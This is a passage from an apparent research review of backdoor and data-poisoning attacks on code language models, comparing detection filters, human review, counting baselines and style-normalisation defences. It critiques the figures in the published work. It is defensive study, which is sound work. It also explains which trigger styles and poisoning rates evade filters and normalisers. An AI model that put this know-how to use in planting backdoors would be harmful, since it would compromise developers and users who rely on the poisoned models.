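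Inserted triggers can also be hard to find when less of the data is poisoned. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, tested the two standard methods on five inserted triggers with 1% of the data poisoned. Spectral signatures found an average of 26% of the poisoned examples in defect detection, 7% in code search and about 1% in both clone detection and code repair. Activation clustering found 17% to 27% in every task except repair, but it also flagged 26% to 34% of the clean examples. It did well only on repair, where it found nearly all the poisoned examples for two of the five triggers. So the advantage style triggers have at 10% poisoning may be much smaller at the rates an attacker could realistically reach.

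### What filtering leaves behind

Ye and colleagues didn't retrain their models on the filtered data, so we don't know whether the backdoors would have survived. A rough calculation suggests that most would have. If a filter with the average rates for CodeT5 processes a dataset with 10% style-poisoned examples, 9.0% of what remains is still poisoned. For the inserted triggers, the average filter leaves between 3.7% and 5.6%, which is far more than most of them need to work. A defender might do much better by choosing the right method, since activation clustering on StarCoder caught every dead-code example without any false alarms, but no method came close to that with style triggers.

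Le and colleagues retrained models after filtering the data with spectral signatures. They poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of a Python summarisation dataset with fixed dead code, varying dead code or AFRAIDOOR's renamed variables, and tried 28 filter settings on each of the nine combinations of trigger and poisoning rate. With the usual settings, all three backdoors disappeared at 1% poisoning. At 5% and 10%, both kinds of dead code still triggered the backdoor at least 98% of the time.

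The smallest attacks were the easiest to stop because every setting deleted 10% or 15% of the data. At 1% poisoning, the filter could delete many clean examples by mistake and still remove nearly all the poisoned ones. At 10%, missing a third of the poisoned examples would leave enough for the attack to work.

Better settings sometimes made a large difference. At 5% poisoning, they cut the success rate of the varying dead-code trigger from 100% to 4.3%. At 1% poisoning, settings with ten or more directions left an average success rate of 10.8%, while those with three or fewer left 97.8%. By Le and colleagues' count, the usual settings weren't the best in six of nine scenarios, although in one of the six the usual and best settings both reduced the success rate to zero. They picked the best settings by measuring how well the backdoor worked afterwards, which a defender who doesn't know the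 trigger can't do.

They also found that the share of poisoned examples caught poorly predicts whether a backdoor survives. Across all their experiments, this catch rate had a rank correlation of 0.31 with the defence's success, compared with 0.76 for the share of the remaining data that is clean. Part of this gap is expected, because the second measure also reflects how much poison there was to begin with. But for style triggers, the only measures we have are the catch rate and the false alarms.

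Spectral signatures can miss every poisoned function when the poisoning rate is very low. Wang and colleagues applied the method to one dataset with 8 poisoned functions among 10,000 and another with 20 among 300,000. It found none of them, although both datasets were enough to plant working backdoors in some models. They flagged only 1.5 times as many functions as were poisoned, 12 in the first dataset and 30 in the second. A defender willing to discard 10% of the data might have caught some. Both studies used only inserted triggers, not style triggers.

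### Can people spot them?

Ye and colleagues also asked 20 people with computer science backgrounds to look for poisoned code. They told ten about backdoors in image models and the other ten about backdoors in text models. Each person reviewed 450 pieces of code, 50 for each of six style triggers and three inserted triggers, and each group decided by majority vote. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of poisoned examples that the group caught, followed by the percentage of the examples it flagged that were poisoned.

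| Trigger | Group told about images | Group told about text |
|---|---|---|
| Dead code | 92 / 78 | 100 / 86 |
| AFRAIDOOR | 58 / 54 | 75 / 64 |
| Name tag | 50 / 43 | 67 / 57 |
| Style | 42 / 36 | 50 / 46 |

Style triggers were the hardest to find, but the margin over name tags is small, and the paper is inconsistent about how many examples in each set of 50 were poisoned. It gives the number as "25% (10 examples)", but 25% of 50 is 12.5, and 10 would be 20%. The catch rates for the inserted triggers are all multiples of one twelfth, so each set probably contained 12 poisoned examples. In that case, the first group caught six name tags, against an average of five style-poisoned examples per set.

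With 12 poisoned examples in each set, the first group would have flagged about 5 poisoned and 9 clean functions in a typical style set, or 42% of the poisoned code and 24% of the clean code. So people could partly distinguish poisoned code from clean code, but they flagged almost twice as many clean functions as poisoned ones. They also had an easier task than a real reviewer, because about a quarter of the code was poisoned and they knew that some of it was.

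### Measuring how natural code looks

Another approach treats a trigger as a disturbance in otherwise predictable code. KillBadCode, the tool that Sun and colleagues built, starts with a small language model that predicts each token from the three before it. They train this model on about 2,000 clean functions. For a function with tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, its average surprise, or cross-entropy, is

$$H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_{i-3}, t_{i-2}, t_{i-1}).$$

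Cross-entropy measures how surprising code is to a language model, and perplexity, the more common measure, is its exponential. KillBadCode deletes one token at a time and checks whether the cross-entropy falls. If it does, the token was out of place. Testing a single function isn't enough to identify a trigger, because ordinary code also contains odd tokens. In one example, deleting the harmless token `hex` lowered the cross-entropy more than deleting the trigger `rb`. The tool therefore adds up each token's effect over the whole dataset, so a trigger repeated in hundreds of functions scores higher than a token that is odd only once. It treats the ten highest-scoring tokens as triggers and deletes every function that contains any of them.

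The tool found every poisoned example in all 20 combinations of five inserted triggers and four tasks. When Sun and colleagues retrained CodeBERT on the filtered defect data, the attack success rate fell from 99% to 34%, close to the clean model's 31%. The tool needed a simple language model to work well. When they replaced that model with the far larger CodeLlama, the tool flagged 93% of the clean functions, apparently because a large model can use distant context to interpret an odd token.

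The false alarm rate averaged 6.8% across the 20 tests, though the abstract gives 8.3%. At 1% poisoning, that rate means deleting about seven clean functions for every poisoned one. The paper reports much higher precision, around 90%, but its figures fit a dataset in which half of the examples are poisoned. Losing 7% of the data is tolerable if the resulting model is clean, but the deletion of a function is weak evidence that whoever wrote it planted a trigger.

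None of the five triggers was a style rewrite, and Ye and colleagues didn't include KillBadCode among their four detectors, so neither paper measures how well it works on style. There is reason to expect it to work poorly, because it looks for a single token whose deletion makes code more natural. In `i = i + 1`, every token is common, and deleting any one of them leaves broken code. In a transposed loop, the unusual part is `(;;)`, but a tool that flagged the semicolon would delete nearly the whole dataset. A version that scored whole constructions might do better.

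Sun and colleagues also tried the word `get` as a trigger, which the tool should miss. `get` appears in 61.48% of the functions in their Python dataset, so adding it to a name makes the code look only slightly more unusual. It hardly worked as a trigger, as expected from the counting argument. An attacker wants a pattern that is rare in clean data but made of ordinary tokens, as many style triggers are.

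### Counting the copies

A rare style helps an attacker get past reviewers, who see one function at a time and can attribute an odd loop to personal taste. But it is easier to notice when someone counts styles across the whole dataset. If the 27,318 C functions in the defect data follow the prevalences in The Stack, about 404 of them contain a name with a leading underscore. An attacker who poisons 1% of the data adds 273 more, a 68% rise. Names in the style of `my_name` would appear in about 6,171 clean functions, so the same 273 additions would raise their count by only 4%.

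In general, with poisoning rate *a* and prevalence *p*, the relative rise in the number of carriers is roughly

$$\frac{a}{p}.$$

In the counting argument, the same ratio determines how strongly the pattern predicts the target label. A rare pattern therefore makes a strong trigger but also leaves a large surplus for the defender to detect, and an attacker who poisons fewer examples to reduce the surplus also weakens the trigger. This tradeoff is only approximate, since real models can learn a backdoor from fewer examples than counting predicts.

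To detect the surplus, a defender has to know how many functions would have the pattern without poisoning. If functions were independent random draws, the number with leading underscores would vary by only about 20 either way and the number of `my_name` functions by about 69, so a surplus of 273 would be noticeable in both cases. But coding style varies from project to project far more than random draws do. If the defender's estimate of each prevalence is off by a tenth, the expected counts are off by about 40 and 617 functions. A surplus of 273 would then still be obvious for leading underscores but undetectable for `my_name` functions.

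An estimate can easily be off by more than that. The defect data comes from only two projects, FFmpeg and QEMU, and contains many leading underscores. A defender who used The Stack as the baseline would find a large surplus of them even in unpoisoned data. A useful baseline would need functions of similar length, in the same language and from similar projects, taken from a source the attacker couldn't have reached. An older snapshot of the same repositories might do.

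The defender also has to know which patterns to count. The catalogue of 25 patterns already gives 300 possible pairs for a composite trigger, and an attacker can choose a pattern that isn't in the catalogue. If the defender counts enough patterns, some will look suspicious by chance.

Ye and colleagues propose two defences, corpus-wide style baselines and records of who submitted each piece of code, but they didn't test either. They also argue that rare patterns are of little use to defenders because code contains many valid but unusual styles. That is a good reason not to flag every transposed loop, but it's less convincing if a defender looks for a sudden surplus of them, especially under a single label. The closest evidence that this might work is DeCoMa's success at finding planted watermarks by counting, but nobody seems to have tried it on style backdoors.

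Counting labels avoids part of the baseline problem, because the defender can compare a pattern's labels with the label mix in the same dataset. But clean data also contains patterns with lopsided label counts.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

A model can acquire something like a backdoor from clean data. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) call these natural backdoors in *Securing Code Understanding*, and looked for them in models they had no reason to think were poisoned. Their search method builds a variable or function name piece by piece, keeping the pieces that push the model towards a chosen output. In one case, renaming `device_id` to `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice` made CodeBERT label a defective function as non-defective.

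On defect detection, the names they found changed the prediction from "defective" to "non-defective" for 57% of functions on CodeBERT, 74% on UniXcoder (another pretrained code model) and 10% on CodeT5. These rates count only functions whose label changed, so they exclude the ordinary mistakes that inflate success rates elsewhere. On summarisation and repair, the rates were mostly below 10%. Versions of StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder with just over a billion parameters had rates of 3% to 10% on summarisation.

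"Natural" is a generous word for some of these names. No programmer is likely to write `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice`, and one of its parts, `Choice`, doesn't occur in the defect data at all. The search may partly be finding inputs that confuse a model for reasons unrelated to its training data. To check, Chen and colleagues looked at whether the parts of each name went with the target output in that data. For each token *t*, they calculated the share *x*ₜ of its occurrences that had the target output, then compared it with the shares for all other tokens:

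$$z = \frac{x_t - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of those shares. They called a token biased if its score was above 3. Unlike the z-score that He and colleagues used for text, this one ignores how often the token occurs. A token that appears once, with the target output, gets the highest possible share, so rare tokens can look biased by luck.

They reported these scores for six names from code search and summarisation on CodeBERT, each containing at least one biased token. They then removed one token at a time. In code search, deleting `filename` from `align_FN_loads_sam_filename` lowered the code's rank from the top 31% of results to the top 41%, while deleting the other parts changed little. The other names followed the same pattern. Removing tokens gives better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the model's output depends on the biased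 token.

However, Chen and colleagues found that the five tokens with the highest bias scores worked much less well as triggers than the names from the search, and only slightly better than random tokens. A lopsided count is therefore a clue about where to look, but it doesn't establish that the model relies on the token.

It is unclear what these results mean, because the biased tokens are closely related to the words they were paired with. The token was `filename` for the query word "file", `Read` for summaries that should say "read", and `Write` for those that should say "write". Programmers usually name functions after what they do, so `Read` is good evidence that a function reads something, and a model that relies on it goes wrong only because someone gave the function a misleading name.

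### Defences against natural backdoors

Chen and colleagues also tested five defences. DeCE changes the training loss to discourage overfitting to triggers, and CodePurify searches each input for suspicious code and replaces it. Unlearning retrains the model on examples that pair the trigger with the correct output. The table gives the average success rate of the natural triggers on defect detection, in percent.

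| Defence | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 6.4 | 68.1 |
| Activation clustering | 23.6 | 11.9 | 28.7 |
| KillBadCode | 43.6 | 4.3 | 62.5 |
| DeCE | 47.1 | 11.6 | 68.4 |
| CodePurify | 15.4 | 4.6 | 29.1 |
| Unlearning | 1.9 | 5.7 | 1.2 |

Methods that filter the training data have no poisoned examples to find here, so their erratic results aren't surprising. Examples with natural triggers also stayed mixed with clean ones in CodeBERT's internal representations. In the last layer, an inserted trigger moved an example's representation almost three times as far as a natural trigger did.

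Unlearning worked far better on the two more vulnerable models, but it can remove only the triggers that a defender has already found. Chen and colleagues point out that they found the test triggers with the same tool whose unlearning method they were testing, which may have favoured that method. They suggest that loops, indentation and formatting could also act as natural triggers, but the tool searches only for names and can't vary a program's structure, so nobody knows how common natural style backdoors are.

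### When is a rare pattern malicious?

Given these results, it is risky to call a pattern malicious just because it is rare, or even because a model relies on it. Chen and colleagues give the example of `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking whether it fits. A defect detector should treat it as a warning sign. They consider a model's reliance on a feature dangerous when it goes beyond what the evidence justifies, and they accept that the boundary isn't always clear.

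Style patterns allow a clearer test than `strcpy` does. If changing `i = i + 1` to `i++` changes a detector's answer, the detector is relying on something irrelevant. But it would fail this test whether an attacker planted the association or the detector learned it from one careless programmer who preferred `i = i + 1`. As Khaddaj and colleagues argued for images, we can't tell which it was from the trained association alone.

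Evidence of an attack has to come from the data. It would help to find that the pattern is more common than in a trustworthy baseline, or that the extra copies all came from a few new accounts. The labels may be the best evidence. In the example with leading underscores, a defender would have about 680 functions to check by hand. If the association were natural, most of the labels would be right. If an attacker had planted it in the way described here, 273 of the functions would be defective code labelled "not defective".

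## Does rewriting code into one style remove the backdoor?

A defender who can't tell a planted habit from an innocent one can try to remove both. Style normalisation means rewriting all code into one style before training or use. Suppose a tool *N* turns every increment into `i++`. A function that counts with `i = i + 1` and the same function with `i++` then come out identical. If *t* is the operation that puts the trigger into a function *x*,

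$$N(t(x)) = N(x).$$

When rewriting removes the trigger from the training data, a poisoned function becomes an ordinary function with a wrong label, and the model has no pattern to connect with that label. When rewriting removes the trigger from inputs at use, the model gives the same answer whether or not the original code contained the trigger, so the attack succeeds only where the model would have made the same mistake anyway. The wrong labels stay in the training data, though, and may still reduce accuracy.

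### Which tools reach which kinds of style

| Tool | Layer of style | Removes | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatter | Layout | Odd spacing, another formatter's layout | Names, increments, loops |
| Renaming tool | Lexical | `_myname` | Increments, loops |
| Rule-based rewriter | Syntactic and semantic | Any construct it has a rule for | Any construct it has no rule for |
| Language model | Potentially all four | Whatever it chooses to change | Whatever it chooses to keep |

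Formatters are the easiest of these tools to use, but they can't remove most style triggers. Renaming works better than one might expect because it can remove leading underscores, which were the strongest style trigger on defect detection.

*Style, Not Self* (2026), a study of whether language models can recognise who wrote code, describes a simple normaliser for Python. It deletes comments and type annotations, renames local variables and parameters to `v0`, `v1` and so on, and prints the program again from its syntax tree. Only four of 3,084 short programs failed to parse. The tool keeps the names of top-level functions and classes because other code calls them, so a naming trigger could survive there. It also has no rules for loops or increments. The tool took three attempts to build, since the first version missed some names and the second broke imports inside functions.

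Renaming variables also removes information that a model needs to summarise code, such as the name `filename`. A tool could instead change only the naming convention, turning `_file_name` into `fileName`, and keep the words.

### One loop pattern, four outcomes

Ye and colleagues tested rule-based rewriting on CodeBERT with the transposed `for` loop as the trigger. They converted the loops in all examples to a single form and measured the attack again. The last column below gives an estimate of how many functions contain the trigger in a dataset of 10,000 functions with 5% poisoning. It uses the prevalences from The Stack and assumes that every poisoned function contains the trigger.

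| Imposed form | Success, 1% poisoned | Success, 5% | Success, 10% | Accuracy, 5% | Poisoned / clean carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 89.1% | 93.7% | 62.1% | 500 / 160 |
| `for` with no condition in its header | 5.2% | 7.2% | 9.0% | 63.5% | 0 / 0 |
| `while` | 86.2% | 89.0% | 93.6% | 62.0% | 500 / 160 |
| Transposed `for` (the trigger) | 96.6% | 99.2% | 100.0% | 61.8% | 500 / 2,800 |

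Rewriting every `for` loop into one form other than the trigger removes the trigger from all the examples, and the backdoor fails. The new form is even rarer in ordinary C than the trigger, appearing in 0.30% of examples, but its rarity doesn't matter because a form shared by every loop has no predictive value.

The 7.2% looks suspiciously low. A detector that missed only 7% of defective functions and was right 63% of the time overall would have to label roughly two thirds of the sound functions defective. Perhaps Ye and colleagues left the test inputs in the transposed form, which the retrained model had never seen and may have tended to label defective. Even so, the fall from 89% is far too large to be due to chance.

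The `while` result is meant to show that normalising an unrelated construct does nothing. But `while` isn't unrelated. By Ye and colleagues' own description, imposing `while` loops replaces `for` loops, and a transposed loop is a `for` loop. The tool may have skipped loops with an empty header. Or it may have translated the header alone, which would give this:

```c
i = 0;
while (1) {
    if (i >= n) break;
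    total += a[i];
    i++;
}
```

An ordinary `for` loop would become `while (i < n)`, which would still differ from the trigger, so the trigger would survive in a new form. A normaliser has to match the whole idiom, not just its first line. The success rates also changed by less than 0.2 points at every poisoning rate. That is surprisingly stable if the tool rewrote most of the loops and the model was trained afresh, because published rates for this trigger at 10% poisoning range from 61% to 94% across experiments. Normalising increments or names would have been a cleaner test.

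The last row is the hardest to explain. Ye and colleagues write that choosing the trigger form as the standard amplifies the attack "by proliferating the triggers". By the counting argument, the attack should weaken, because about 2,800 clean functions now contain the trigger with their original labels. The poisoned share of functions containing the trigger therefore falls from about 76% to 15%. This case should also give the model the same information as the successful defence, since every `for` loop looks alike in both.

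The model might have learned to call any function with a `for` loop "not defective", which would count as a successful attack. But if the clean test functions had also been in the imposed form, that rule would have lowered accuracy by about two to four points, and the reported drop at 5% poisoning is only 0.3 points. Perhaps the tool missed many of the clean loops. Until someone repeats the experiment, the 99.2% is weak evidence that normalisation can backfire.

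A defender against rare triggers can avoid this by choosing the most common form as the standard. That doesn't work when the trigger is a formatter's layout, because a team may have adopted that style. A team using a ready-made poisoned model would have to reformat its prompts into a clearly different style, since small changes aren't enough. When Tran and colleagues also trained a model on slightly altered versions of the trigger style, changing one to five formatter settings left the attack's success rate for input-checking flaws between 98.3% and 98.9%.

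### Removing half of a composite trigger

A normaliser with incomplete rules may remove only one part of a composite trigger. To simulate this, Ye and colleagues trained models on pairs of patterns and tested them on functions containing only one of the two. These are the success rates for three of the pairs at 5% poisoning.

| Trigger in training | Both patterns | First pattern only | Second pattern only |
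|---|---|---|---|
| `_myname` and `i=i+1` | 100.0% | 99.5% | 27.7% |
| `++i` and `do-while` | 85.0% | 29.9% | 84.2% |
| `myName` and `i=i+1` | 92.2% | 56.4% | 72.3% |

In the first two pairs, the attack depends almost entirely on one pattern. Removing the increment barely affects the attack, while removing the name or the loop reduces success to a level that ordinary mistakes might largely explain. In the third pair, both patterns matter.

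These results also weaken the case for using composite triggers to make triggers rarer. A model trained on `++i` with `do-while` reacts to `do-while` alone, so clean functions with a `do-while` loop would probably set off the backdoor even without `++i`.

The test removed patterns only from the inputs. If the defender had also removed them from the training data, the model would have learned the remaining pattern as its only trigger. When `i=i+1` was the only trigger, it succeeded over 70% of the time at 5% poisoning, compared with 27.7% in this test. Standardising names in the training data as well, but not increments, might therefore leave a stronger backdoor than standardising names only in the inputs.

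### Language models as rewriters

A language model can rewrite code into one style without a list of rules. Ye and colleagues asked ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and several versions of Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek, to rewrite poisoned code in a standard style. They used 100 examples for each attack and counted how often the rewriting disrupted the trigger.

| Trigger | Lowest of ten models | Highest | Average |
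|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 48.2% | 76.7% | 63.5% |
| AFRAIDOOR | 92% | 100% | 97.4% |
| Name tag | 78% | 99% | 95.1% |
| Dead code | 93% | 100% | 98.6% |

The gap probably exists because dead code looks like a mistake, so a model asked to tidy a function deletes it. A `do-while` loop is valid code, so the model is likely to leave it unchanged unless the prompt includes an instruction to change it.

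Larger models weren't consistently better at disrupting the style triggers. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 disrupted 71% of them and the 72-billion-parameter version 66%. The 14-billion-parameter version disrupted 48.2%, the lowest rate of the ten models, although the paper calls it "the most effective defense". Llama 3 70B did best. All ten models are old by late-2026 standards, and a newer one might do much better if the prompt named the constructs to standardise.

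Disruption means that the visible pattern is gone. Ye and colleagues didn't retrain any model on the rewritten code, so they didn't measure whether attack success fell. If a rewriter removes a pattern from 63% of the samples that contain it, poisoned and clean alike, the share of the remaining samples that are poisoned doesn't change, and the pattern predicts the target label as well as before. Poisoned samples that still contain the pattern fall from 5% of the dataset to about 1.8%. Style triggers averaged 70% success on defect detection at 1% poisoning, so the backdoor would probably survive in a weaker form. If the defender also rewrote each input when the model was used, an attacker's trigger would get through about 37% of the time.

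### Is full normalisation impractical?

Ye and colleagues conclude that unifying style can work but is impractical, partly because there are so many constructs to cover. Their catalogue has nine types of pattern, and Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen found 94 different rewrites in 28 publications (*Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, 2025). A defender needs a rule for every construct in every language, because an attacker can use any construct that has no rule.

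Many constructs would make poor triggers because few functions contain them. Hort and colleagues applied 16 rewrites to the 2,732 test functions in Devign, a defect-detection dataset. Four rewrites, which change whitespace, comments or dead code, worked on every function. Another, which changes how variables are initialized, worked on 60%. The rest rarely applied, some to just three functions. A defender could start with the few constructs common enough to be useful to an attacker.

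Cost is a weaker objection. Ye and colleagues argue that rewriting millions of examples with a language model is too slow and expensive for routine use, but Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) rewrote 24.1 million samples of public Python code for *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*. They first discarded code with syntax errors or low linter scores, then had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the rest to follow Google's style guide. A second pass made the programs self-contained and more efficient. An 8-billion-parameter model that continued its training on the result scored 17 points higher on HumanEval than one trained on a leading filtered dataset. The style pass alone added at least seven points, so a developer might pay for the rewriting even without a security reason.

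Fujii and colleagues didn't test their method on backdoors, and it wouldn't suit every dataset. Its second pass deliberately changes algorithms, which could fix the bugs a defect detector should learn from.

Rule-based rewriting takes much less compute. Ye and colleagues report that their tool's running time grows linearly with the size of the syntax tree, and a defender could use the same kind of tool to remove patterns. They also call for normalisers of this type that need little compute.

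The more serious problem is that rewriting rules contain mistakes. Hort and colleagues applied 39 supposedly safe rewrites from four published projects to Devign and checked up to 20 results of each by hand. They found that 23 changed what at least one function did. One rule moved a variable's declaration into the first of two loops, so the second loop used a variable that no longer existed. A renaming rule from *RoPGen* did not handle assembly code embedded in C functions.

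A single bad result was enough to reject a rule, so the share of damaged functions may be much lower than 23 in 39 suggests. A few broken functions would hardly matter in a large pretraining dataset. They matter more in defect detection, where a rewrite that adds a bug also makes the label wrong. (Hort and colleagues also describe 54% of Devign's functions as non-vulnerable, whereas Ye and colleagues give 54.2% as the defective share. If Hort and colleagues are right, the target label's share among carriers in the leading-underscore example rises from 68% to about 73%.)

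A careful tool skips rewrites that might change a program's behaviour, but it can't always recognise them. *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a Python program's syntax tree doesn't give a variable's type. If `x` is a list, `x += y` changes the existing list, while `x = x + y` creates a new one, so swapping them may affect other code that uses the original list. A trigger can also remain wherever the tool skips a rewrite.

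A team that normalises its training data usually has to normalise inputs too. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) compared three ways of cleaning up whitespace and line breaks, and found that models generally did best when training and test code were cleaned up the same way. More extensive rewrites can have a larger effect. Hort and colleagues found that rewriting a function changed the answers of two defect detectors 49% of the time, with no backdoor involved.

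Normalising the training data is enough to stop an attacker who can only add data, so the inputs need rewriting mainly to keep the model accurate. Users of a downloaded model, however, can normalise only its inputs. For code completion, this means rewriting unfinished programs as someone types.

Hort and colleagues also tried combining a detector's predictions across several rewritten versions of each function. Averaging them cut one detector's accuracy from 64.7% to 52.5%, about what guessing would achieve. That loss makes averaging hard to use as a defence, even though most versions wouldn't contain the trigger.

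### Training a model to ignore style

Instead of changing the code, a developer can try to change how a model responds to it. The method of He and colleagues, called InvPT, gives an existing model extra training on functions and rewritten versions of them. The rewrites rename variables, convert between `for` and `while`, change increments, and swap the branches of `if` statements. If *zᵢ* is the model's representation of function *i*, and *P*(*i*) is the set of other versions of that function in the same batch, the added loss for *i* is

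$$-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)},$$

where *τ* is a constant. The loss is low when versions of the same function have similar representations and different functions don't. The training took about 80 GPU-hours per model.

InvPT helped, but not enough to rely on. On a Java clone-detection test, CodeBERT's score fell from 77.3 to 51.2 when He and colleagues applied all the rewrites to the test code. With InvPT, it scored 59.3 on the rewritten code. Across all their models and datasets, InvPT recovered a median of 29.6% of the lost performance on clone detection and 8.7% on classifying programs by the problem they solve. The test used the same kinds of rewrite as the training, so unfamiliar ones might cause larger losses.

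He and colleagues didn't test backdoors. They also avoided Devign and BigCloneBench, the datasets used for most of the defect-detection and clone-detection results on style triggers, because of doubts about their labels.

InvPT alone may not be enough to stop a style backdoor, because the developer still has to fine-tune the model for a task, and poisoned data at that stage can move the weights back towards using style. Randomising style during fine-tuning is more direct. Suppose a tool rewrites the `for` loops in each function, clean or poisoned, into one of three forms at random. Each form then appears in about a third of the poisoned functions and a third of the clean functions with loops, so no form predicts the target label better than another. The model also sees all three forms in training, so inputs shouldn't need rewriting when the model is in use. Randomising depends on the same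 rules as a normaliser and has the same gaps, and nobody seems to have tested it against style triggers.

*Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (2026) presents a method meant to guarantee that, within a certain boundary, no behaviour-preserving rewrite can change a model's answer. The method needs no retraining or access to the model's internals, which would be useful for a downloaded model. But the guarantee concerns rewrites that exploit a model's ordinary mistakes, so the method would need separate tests on planted triggers.

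Ignoring style is also the wrong goal for models that write code. If a programmer renames a variable, a completion should use the new name. He and colleagues express this as a requirement that a change *T* to the input produce a matching change *M* in the output:

$$g(T(x)) = M(g(x)).$$

A completion model that meets this requirement would write the same program in whatever layout the programmer uses, so a formatter's style couldn't switch on a security flaw. He and colleagues leave this to future work. *SemRep* (2026) comes closer by training a code-editing model on equivalent rewrites, and reports that the model stays robust when the style of its input changes. But the test programs were mostly calls to PyTorch, a machine-learning library, so there was little style to change.
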